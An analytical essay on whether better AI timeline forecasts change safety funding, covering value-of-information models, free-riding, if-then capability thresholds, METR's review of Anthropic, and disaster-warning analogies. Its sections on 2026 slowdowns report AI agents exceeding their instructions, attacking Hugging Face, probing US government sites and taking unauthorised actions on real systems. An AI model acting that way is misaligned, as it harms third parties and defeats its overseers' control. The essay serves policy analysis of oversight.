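One person who replied to Ord in 2014 pointed out that if AI might come in either 10 or 50 years, a researcher starting now would do a larger share of all the safety work in the 10-year case. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the same idea in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", in 20 to 70 years.

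He starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. It is then reasonable to assume that each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the first case. If r is the total work that a problem will ever receive and n is how relevant today's work will prove, the chance that a little extra work solves the problem is proportional to n/r. Multiplying by p, the probability of facing the problem at all, gives the value of the extra work:

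v ∝ p · n / r

Early AI is less likely (lower p), but it would leave others less time to contribute (lower r) and make present work more likely to be relevant (higher n). Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute to estimate each ratio.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
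| Total work the problem will receive, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as one aimed at late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

This calculation ignores growth, so Cotton-Barratt built another model that makes growth as important as possible. If work on each problem grows exponentially and existing work leads to more work, adding 1% to the work done so far adds 1% to the total at every later date. The value of extra work then depends on p and on how much work already exists, and the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. In this model, work aimed at late AI is worth about 50% more than work aimed at early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two results, and concluded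 only weakly that people should put more into early scenarios.

Whether a better forecast should change how safety work is allocated depends on the model. The median ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance that AI comes early, if it comes within 70 years. In the model without growth, an extra unit of work should go to early AI unless that chance falls below about 6%, so raising it from 18% to 30% would not change where the unit goes. In the growth model the threshold is 25%, so the same increase would move the unit from late AI to early AI. A funder would therefore need to know how safety work grows before she could judge how much a better forecast was worth.

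### Objections to favouring early scenarios

Cotton-Barratt warned against taking the output at face value, and the range of the estimates alone is a good reason not to. The first model gives 0.12 using the lowest answer for each ratio and 153 using the highest.

The assumption about diminishing returns matters as much as the estimates. If the chance of success grew with the square root of effort instead of its logarithm, the tenfold difference in total work would change the value of extra work by a factor of only a little over three, and early and late work would be almost equally valuable. If success required a minimum effort that nobody could reach in time, early AI would be the hopeless state from the table above, and a small team would achieve nothing however neglected the problem was.

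If early AI has a 1% chance of happening, people who prepare for it have a 99% chance of looking as if they wasted their careers. Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of this probably kept people from doing worthwhile work. But he also accepted that if a large, confident effort prepared for early AI and it didn't arrive, this could embarrass the whole field and make it harder to raise money for the more likely case of late AI.

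Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that work on early scenarios may save a less valuable future. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates its own research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It predicts that fast, early progress would make a handful of people more likely to seize power, while late progress would leave authoritarian countries with more influence. Its two sets of estimates make a future without an AI takeover 29% or 54% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027, ignoring how likely each date is.

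These figures are very uncertain. One author gave a 57% chance that people with good enough values would hold power in the 2027 case, and the other gave 16%. They say the ranking could have reversed if they had made the estimates on a different day. The note's separate advice for researchers and funders is more useful. The authors think experienced researchers should probably concentrate on early scenarios, because these researchers can start today and are scarce if AI comes soon. In the authors' view, funders should focus more on 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and because slower progress might give funders time to hire AI systems to do safety research. A forecast that gives a researcher good reason to change jobs could therefore be a poor reason for a foundation to change its budget.

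### How much a better date is worth

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Tristan Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder gains from a more accurate forecast. Cook calculated the best spending schedule for a funder who expected AI to match human abilities around 2027, and another for a funder who expected it around 2039. He then calculated how much each would gain by learning that the other was right and switching schedules. He measured success by the probability that AI goes well, discounted for the chance that some other disaster happens first. Switching raised this measure by 18% to 45%, depending on the model and on which funder was wrong.

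Those gains go to someone who was almost certain and wrong. Changing an estimated probability of early AI by less than 10 percentage points brought little or no gain, and even a change from 40% to 60% brought very little. Many updates in the 2026 forecasting debates were probably smaller than that, at least among people who already followed AI closely. Cook chose the parameters himself and was less confident in these results than in his earlier work on spending, so the pattern deserves more weight than the percentages.

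In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending 3% at most. If they were right, a funder in 2022 could tell that she should spend more without knowing whether AGI would arrive in 2027 or 2039. Better forecasts would have helped her decide how much more, but waiting for them before spending more would have been a mistake.

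### Private gain and public benefit

The calculations above treat the funder's gain as society's gain. But someone who learns something about AI may use it to make money at other people's expense. Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) showed that such knowledge can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to society as a whole.

He distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is learning early what everybody will eventually find out, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding something that would stay hidden if nobody looked, such as a property of a material. A forecast of when AI will reach some ability is foreknowledge, so it is valuable only because it comes early, while a method for controlling AI would be a discovery.

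In Hirshleifer's example, each person expects 200 units of corn if the harvest is good and 80 if it is poor. Before the harvest, they can trade claims that pay out corn only if the harvest is good or only if it is poor. One person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. She sells her poor-harvest claims, which she knows are worthless, and can buy claims to another 133 units of the good harvest. If everyone had learned this at once, prices would have adjusted immediately and each person would have ended up with 200 units. The information doesn't increase the harvest in either case, so her extra 133 units come from her neighbours.

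Information becomes socially valuable once people can change what they produce. Suppose each person can also invest in either of two crops, the first of which pays off only in a good harvest and the second only in a poor one. Public news that the harvest will be good leads everyone to invest in the first. Someone who learns this privately may still invest in the second, because she can sell her claims to it at the old price to people who haven't heard the news.

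Hirshleifer's result gives one important reason to make AI progress visible. An investor with inside knowledge of an unreleased model can profit by buying shares in chipmakers, but her profit does not make AI safer. Universities, safety funders and labour ministries could use the same knowledge to change what they do, but they may never get it if it stays private. Bostrom cites Hirshleifer for the related point that a developer can profit from being the first to know that a technology has become feasible.

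Speculators have a reason to publish what they know after placing their bets, because prices then move in their favour. This helps somewhat to spread information about capabilities, which affects share prices. It helps much less with information about loss of control, since nobody could collect on a correct bet that AI would destroy the economy. The amount investors pay for AI forecasts is also a poor guide to the forecasts' value to society. Hirshleifer compares such research to a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. The owners may happily pay for it together because each expects to win money from the others.

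Public foreknowledge can also do some harm. Hirshleifer showed that cautious people might pay to keep news secret until they had finished trading, because an early announcement makes some of them poorer before they can insure themselves. A translator could insure against AI taking her work while the outcome was uncertain, but once everybody knew it would, no insurer would sell her an affordable policy. The gain from early news may outweigh this harm when people can use the news to produce something better. With five years' notice the translator could retrain, but with a month's notice she would bear most of the loss and get little of the benefit.

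## Whether safety investment follows the forecasts

AI developers, governments and charities could all fund work on controlling AI, but a good forecast does not oblige any of them to. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training and moved resources to safety, though they mostly did so shortly after embarrassing incidents. Cases in which a forecast alone shifted much funding are hard to find.

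### What the payers have spent

The first large commitments to AI safety came in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. The British government set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American institute in 2024. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligent AI.

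OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. Jan Leike, who co-led it, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Forecasts had not become more reassuring in the meantime, so a change in forecasts cannot explain why OpenAI abandoned its promise, even if earlier forecasts had prompted it.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). AI-driven research and development used about 12% that week. The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research. Safety work may also need more people and less computing power than training does, in which case 6% would understate the effort.

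OpenAI put more resources into safety over the summer. According to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, the company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour.

Spending on everything else is far larger. Liu also reports, from investors' accounts, that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion from April to June, which implies costs of about $19 billion. The £100 million that Britain set aside in 2023 would cover about 14 hours of those costs. The $19 billion includes sales staff and serving customers as well as building better models, but the gap would still be very large if only half of it went on capabilities.

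None of these figures shows whether safety spending rises when forecasts get worse, because each is a single observation. They also cannot be added together, because they measure different things: spending in pounds, a share of one company's research computing, and the overhead of a monitoring system. Anthropic's 6% is a useful baseline because the company disclosed its first serious incidents less than two weeks after the week that figure covers. If Anthropic published this share every quarter, outsiders could see how it changed.

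Staff numbers are no clearer. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can hardly measure how a team's size responds to evidence when they cannot agree whether the team exists.

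### What came before each slowdown

The slowdowns of 2026 are easier to date than the spending.

| Date in 2026 | What had just happened | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and a coming OpenAI model showed signs of dangerous hacking ability | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| August | Anthropic and AISI disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real systems | Anthropic paused some training and changed its security and alignment practices |
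| 25 September | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites | OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours |
| 30 November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |

Three of the four rows begin with an incident. The order alone does not prove that incidents caused the slowdowns, because forecasts were changing in the same months. For example, the first of two reasons Amodei gives for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

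In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says it had already described both problems in earlier system cards. This information was therefore public before the models' break-ins, but Anthropic made the changes it lists in the month after them. It may already have been working on the problems, and the incidents may have shown that they were worse than it thought.

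OpenAI's September pause suggests that publicity matters too. The behaviour on government websites dated from the summer, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company halted training just hours after disclosing it. OpenAI may have needed the intervening weeks to understand what had happened. If not, public knowledge of the behaviour seems to have influenced the company more than the behaviour itself. Visibility would then also be useful because it makes inaction embarrassing, which Bostrom did not emphasise.

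The November delay is the best candidate for a decision based on foresight. Amodei said it was meant to hold the company to a higher standard of safety, and that no incident or specific concern had prompted it (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei's essay says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Bostrom hoped for such a reallocation, but it came after a summer of incidents, so it is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have done the same with the forecasts alone.

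Another, more sceptical commenter asks whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and was going to use its computers for later stages anyway. Liu quotes similar doubts about OpenAI, including the worry that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that went badly. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether a company paused for safety or for one of these other reasons, but an evaluator inside the company could by checking what the computers did during the pause.

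### Why each payer waits for the others

Suppose five developers can each pay 4 for a safety programme that reduces everybody's risk. Each programme lowers the five developers' combined expected loss by 10, split equally, so each developer gains 2 from every programme, whoever pays for it.

| What the developers do | Result for a developer that pays | Result for one that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | – | 0 |
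| One pays | −2 | 2 |
| Four pay | 4 | 8 |
| All five pay | 6 | – |

All five would be better off if everybody paid than if nobody did, but each does better by keeping its 4, whatever the others do. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it applies to governments and charities as well as companies.

A better forecast may not solve this problem. Suppose new evidence shows that the danger is 50% larger, so that each programme avoids a loss of 15. A developer's share of the benefit rises from 2 to 3, which is still less than the cost of 4, so no developer has a selfish reason to start a programme, even though the five together are now worth 75 and cost 20. The danger would have to more than double from its original level before any developer would pay for a programme alone. The value-of-information calculations in the previous section left this problem out because they assumed a single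 funder who cared about the whole loss.

In reality the problem is probably worse, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm do not own an AI company. A developer that spends on safety may also fall behind its rivals. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that this competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety.

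Some companies say their choices depend on their rivals. Anthropic published its measurements of research and computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. Rivals reacted very differently to much the same news in the August slowdown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's caution with Mark Zuckerberg's argument that the real danger is concentrating AI in a few companies.

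A developer can think the risk is very high and still rationally keep building AI. The commenter who described Anthropic's transfers of staff gives an example in which AI has an 80% chance of going well if your company builds it first and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would make things worse, even if a slowdown by everyone would be better than either company building it first. The main weakness of this reasoning is that every company can believe it is the careful one.

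The free-rider problem is weaker for incidents, which may be why they have led to quicker responses than forecasts have. When OpenAI's agents attack another company, OpenAI suffers much of the harm through bad publicity, legal trouble and lost customers. Preventing the next attack would therefore largely benefit OpenAI, while preventing a loss of control in 2030 would mostly benefit other people.

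Amodei thinks companies can make safety an advantage in other ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He reports that other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits do this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic pulls others into a faster race while encouraging them to be responsible. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that his approach works better when a company is in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

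Governments could fund safety work that no company will, but, like companies, they watch their rivals. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers. According to Condon, Trump later told reporters that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take set safety measures once a model reaches a set capability. It is meant to bind spending to evidence, so that nobody has to win the argument about forecasts first. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can sign it cheaply, because by her own reckoning she will not have to pay for a long time. A commitment of this kind works in several steps:

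1. The developer names a capability that would be dangerous without better safeguards, such as being able to automate its own research.
2. It sets an early-warning threshold some way below that capability, and a test for it.
3. It says in advance what it will do when a model passes, for example improve security or stop training.
4. Somebody runs the test often enough to notice and decides whether the model has passed.
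5. The developer carries out the measures, and waits if they are not ready.

An early warning has to come far enough before the danger to leave the developer time to finish preparing. If a developer needs three months and assumes Anthropic's older rate of 15.5 points a year on its capability index, it would set the warning threshold 3.9 points below the dangerous level. At the later rate of 28.8 points a year, a model's score would cross that gap in about seven weeks. A threshold that gave enough notice when the company wrote it can therefore give too little once progress speeds up.

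OpenAI's August slowdown partly followed this pattern. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Liu reports that this evidence triggered stricter internal security requirements, which is how an early warning is supposed to work. But the incident happened at about the same time, so this is a poor test of whether the threshold alone would have been enough to cause the slowdown.

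The company that sets a threshold usually also runs the test and bears the consequences. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right, thresholds add little to the judgement of the people in charge. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count, since otherwise they have not committed to anything.

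### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate research, using AI research as an early proxy for other fields. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

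The most sceptical answer that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. At best, the survey could have ruled out a risk above 50%, but Anthropic used it to support the claim that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with the other 11, so nobody would have found out if some of them had also misread the question, in the other direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five to change their minds, but correcting only the alarming answers tends to make a survey look more reassuring than it should.

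METR's more basic objection was to the threshold itself. AI could run all the experiments, write the code and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Research would not be fully automated, but progress might become dramatically faster, and most of the danger would already have arrived. In May, METR called the February report's evidence inadequate because of gaps like these. It recommended that Anthropic track indicators that change earlier, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research.

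By August, Anthropic was assessing whether its pace of progress had doubled, and it privately estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of just under two. In the November review described earlier, METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

In the May review, METR accepted the conclusion but rejected the reasoning behind it. In the November review, it doubted the conclusion itself, and a small change in method was enough to move the estimate across the threshold. More access gave METR better evidence but did not make the threshold easier to apply.

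### What a disputed threshold triggers

METR's finding had no automatic effect, because METR reviews Anthropic's decisions and does not make them. The February report would have required little even if Anthropic had clearly lost confidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It said that Anthropic's risk reports would then have to become more comprehensive. More analysis is useful, but it is a weak response if the company needs better safeguards.

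Whether the speed-up is 1.9 or 2.1 should matter little, since the danger is almost the same. It matters only because a commitment sets a threshold on a gradual change, so someone has to decide what happens when it is unclear whether the threshold has been crossed.

In the previous section's main example, the funder's loss was 16 for missing a dangerous situation and 3 for a false alarm. With those losses, she should act once the chance of danger exceeds 3/(3 + 16), or about 16%. By this standard, a company would often have reason to act when it is plausible that it has crossed its threshold, and waiting until this is more likely than not would be far too late.

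Commitments could therefore require the measures to start unless the developer could show that crossing the threshold was unlikely. This would sometimes cause pointless delays, but it would also give the developer a reason to collect better evidence than a 16-person survey, because the measures would start if it remained uncertain.

After the November review, Anthropic did much more than write a longer report, but it did not present its actions as the result of the threshold. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause in general releases 25 days after METR published. Anthropic's first slowdown had not followed its rules closely either. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Mills and Sabin (2026) note that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety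 guardrails were followed. In both cases, people inside the company seem to have decided what was sensible at the time. Such decisions are better than ignoring the danger, but rivals and governments cannot plan around them as they could around a rule.

### How much time the slowdowns bought

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a lot of time for a company to lose, but the delay probably has a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

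The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, added the six-week delay to its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 6% of its length, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay affects pretraining while Anthropic's other research continues, so much of the work that leads to better models goes on as before.

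Anthropic's other experiment may achieve more. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic continued this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer waits that Amodei wants the law to require would have larger effects.

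These estimates come from one model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only time. Anthropic delayed training to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If six weeks of work prevents a theft, or fixes a fault that the next model would have inherited, the delay could be very valuable even if dangerous AI arrives no later. Moving researchers to safety work also directly improves the ratio of safety work to capability work, which Häggström considered more important than the speed of AI progress.

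*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety. Sam Altman said in August that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. In September OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did not say what evidence would make it confident, so outsiders cannot judge whether a given pause was long enough.

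Lifland thinks all of this is far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. They agree that AI is moving too fast and differ mainly over how long alignment will take and what China would do, so a better forecast of AI's speed would not settle their dispute.

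### Pricing a disaster before it happens

Safety spending responds to incidents partly because an incident has a visible cost. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (2026), Daniel Carpenter proposes estimating such costs in advance. He points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

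The terrorism exercise is part of a federal programme that shares insurers' losses after a large attack. The Treasury collects data from insurers, including what a specified attack would cost. For AI, officials might describe a cyberattack that shuts down several hospitals and a regional power grid for two weeks, and ask each insurer what it would owe. The answers would show who would bear the losses, how much would be uninsured, and whether one event could bankrupt several insurers. An insurer that found it had a large exposure would have its own reason to ask customers about their safeguards.

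This would give a safety funder the size of the loss but not its probability, which the funder also needs. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion. An insurer who puts the chance at 0.1% a year would need $100 million a year to cover it, while one who puts it at 3% would need $3 billion. Terrorism insurers face a similar difficulty, because they have few large attacks to learn from and their adversaries adapt.

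Pricing would also do little about free riding unless developers had to pay for the losses. In the example with five developers, a company that bore the whole loss of 10 would spend 4 to avoid it. Liability or compulsory insurance could push developers toward such spending for disasters that a company and its insurers can afford, but neither would work for a catastrophe that left no one to claim compensation.

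## What warnings have achieved for other hazards

Economists have measured how weather forecasts affect the people who receive them. Storms and rainy seasons recur, so researchers can compare people who had a good forecast with people who had a poor one or none. It is harder to tell what warnings achieved for the year-2000 computer fault and the COVID-19 pandemic because each happened only once, but in that respect they are more like the arrival of advanced AI.

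### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Indian farmers have to decide what to plant, and on how much land, before they know when the monsoon will come. A monsoon that arrives three weeks late cuts rice yields by about 2% to 3% and cotton yields by 5% to 9%. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested whether a forecast helps. In 2022 they took 250 villages in the state of Telangana, with 1,240 sampled households, and randomly chose 100 villages to receive offers of a forecast, 50 to receive offers of insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to receive no offer.

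The forecast came about 40 days before the rains, early enough for farmers to change their crops. Farmers heard that the forecast had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. A crop research institute that had worked in the region for decades helped deliver it, and more than 85% of the farmers took it up.

Interviewers measured beliefs by asking each farmer to spread ten beans across two-week periods, with more beans on the periods when arrival seemed likelier. Farmers in the villages that got nothing were wrong by about ten days on average. The forecast reduced this error by 26%, a modest improvement of about two and a half days. Farmers who received it seem to have combined it with their own opinions instead of simply accepting it.

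The forecast was for an average monsoon, which was bad news for farmers who had expected an early one and good news for those who had expected a late one. The table compares each group with similar farmers who got no forecast. An asterisk marks differences too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance.

| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Spending on the farm | Chance of growing a cash crop |
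|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | −22% | −9%* | +2 points* |
| Average monsoon | −3%* | −4%* | +5 points* |
| Late monsoon | +21% | +31% | +17 points |

Across all farmers, these changes roughly cancelled out, so someone looking only at average investment would have concluded that the forecast had no effect. Bostrom's claim about AI safety is also about where money goes, so total safety spending could be a poor test of it.

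Food consumption per person rose by 7% in the forecast villages, and a broader index of economic well-being rose slightly. The effect on farm profits is much less clear, because floods in July destroyed many crops. The forecast had correctly predicted when the monsoon would arrive, but not the floods. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those who had received good news produced 57% more, but Burlig and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

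*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that well-being improved most among farmers who had received bad news. It also found that insurance raised investment mainly among farmers who expected an early monsoon, the same farmers who invested less after getting the forecast. Insurance reduced their losses in a bad season but did not help them recognise that one was coming.

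The trial covers one season in which the forecast was correct, and a wrong forecast could have hurt the farmers who trusted it. Farmers' trust seems to depend on accuracy. *Forecasting Profitability*, by Rosenzweig and Udry, found that Indian farmers responded more to the government's rainfall forecasts in areas where those forecasts were more accurate, and not at all where the forecasts had no skill.

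A forecast also has to reach people and bear on a choice they face. Burlig and colleagues found no sign that the forecast spread to neighbours in the same villages who had not been given it. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) describes focus groups in which farmers generally did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon. A forecast that counted such early rain as the monsoon's start would have done little to change their decisions, even if it met the meteorologists' definition, so the forecasters changed the definition. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) reports that a government-led effort sent AI monsoon forecasts to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025.

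### More accurate hurricane forecasts

Officials have days rather than weeks to prepare for a hurricane. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. For each county, they reconstructed the official forecasts issued one to three days before landfall and compared them with the actual winds.

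Forecasts of hurricane-force winds clearly increased federal emergency funding for protection. Counties with such a forecast received $36 million more than counties with a forecast of weaker winds. Before Hurricane Irma, for example, Miami-Dade County was able to pay for more than 9,500 hours of police overtime, partly to evacuate people.

Molina and Rudik tested whether the preparations worked by comparing counties that had similar winds but different forecast errors. Where the forecast wind speed was 10 metres per second too low, damage was $220 million higher per county than with a perfect forecast. They compared counties in the same state and the same storm, which removes much of the bias that could arise because storms that strengthen suddenly are hard to forecast and might also be more destructive for other reasons.

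They then estimated what greater accuracy is worth. If σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error and β is how much costs rise with each unit of squared error, a small reduction in σ saves money at the rate

value of improvement = 2σβ

The error is squared because large mistakes in either direction cost disproportionately more than small ones. For counties with hurricane-force winds, β was about $5.5 million. At the average σ of 1.4 metres per second, each metre per second taken off σ saves about $15 million per county. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require a list of everything people did to protect themselves.

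In 2007, the US government began a programme to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in predicted wind speed have since fallen by about 3% a year, compared with 0.4% a year before. Molina and Rudik estimate in the February 2026 revision of their paper that the faster improvement cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website puts the reduction at 23%, with the same saving per hurricane. The programme cost about $250 million from 2009 to 2019. Better computers and satellites would probably have brought some of the improvement without the programme, but even a small share of the savings would have covered its cost.

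These benefits come from forecasts of a particular storm. Molina and Rudik cite research suggesting that annual forecasts of the whole hurricane season do not affect options prices, possibly because people told to expect a bad season still don't know whether a storm will hit their town. Many forecasts about AI are more like these seasonal forecasts.

### The year-2000 computer fault

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculated ages, interest or expiry dates. Everyone knew when this would happen. Programmers also knew how to fix it, by storing four digits or by adding a rule that treated low numbers as years in the 2000s. Each bank or hospital knew it was responsible for its own systems and would suffer if they failed.

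Even so, most organisations started late. The programmer Bob Bemer published warnings in the 1970s, but most of the repair work took place in the second half of the 1990s. Governments then pushed companies to disclose their progress. American regulators required this of listed companies, and in 1998 Congress limited the use of such statements as evidence in lawsuits, to encourage companies to share what they knew.

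The US Commerce Department estimated that the country would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K computer bug, and the consultancy Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. In one of the more serious failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

People still dispute whether so much spending was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small organisations that had done little had few problems either, so it would often have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed. Martyn Thomas, who had led repair work for the consultancy Deloitte, replied to sceptics in 2019 that the faults were real and engineers had fixed many of them. Countries that spent little also relied less on old computer systems and could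 use software that American companies had already corrected. Both may be largely right. Banks could hardly have waited for their payment systems to fail, but checking every office device was probably a waste of money.

### Exercise Cygnus and the pandemic that came

For years, the British government had ranked pandemic influenza among the most serious risks to the country. In October 2016 it held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic at its peak, with about 950 participants from ministries, the health service and local government. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were inadequate for a severe pandemic. A particular worry was whether social care could cope if hospitals discharged patients to make room.

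Officials acted on some of this, drafting emergency legislation that later helped them write the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper obtained a copy, so care homes and opposition politicians could not use it to press for changes beforehand.

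Britain had also prepared for the wrong disease. The inquiry's first report, in 2024, criticised planners for concentrating on influenza and for focusing on coping with a pandemic's effects while paying too little attention to stopping its spread. Officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in a smaller exercise, Alice, earlier in 2016, but did not go on to build a large system for testing and tracing contacts. South Korea expanded its testing and tracing after an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people there in 2015. A damaging incident seems to have had more effect than a rehearsal, as with the AI developers' slowdowns in 2026.

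International rankings of preparedness did not, at first sight, predict which countries would do well against Covid-19. The Global Health Security Index of October 2019 ranked the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries, and both then had very high death tolls. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* of 177 countries found no clear link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

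However, high-ranking countries tend to have older populations and to count deaths more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, adjusted for both and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. Preparedness therefore probably helped, but an index of laws and laboratories cannot measure whether leaders will use them in time or people will follow the leaders' advice.

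### When successful preparation looks like a false alarm

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning appears to have been wrong. Suppose an observer thinks the danger from the year-2000 computer bug was equally likely to be real or exaggerated. Suppose also that the chance of a quiet New Year was 95% if the danger was real and repairs were made, and 99% if it was exaggerated. After a quiet New Year, she should raise the probability of exaggeration only from 50% to 51%, but many people drew a much stronger conclusion.

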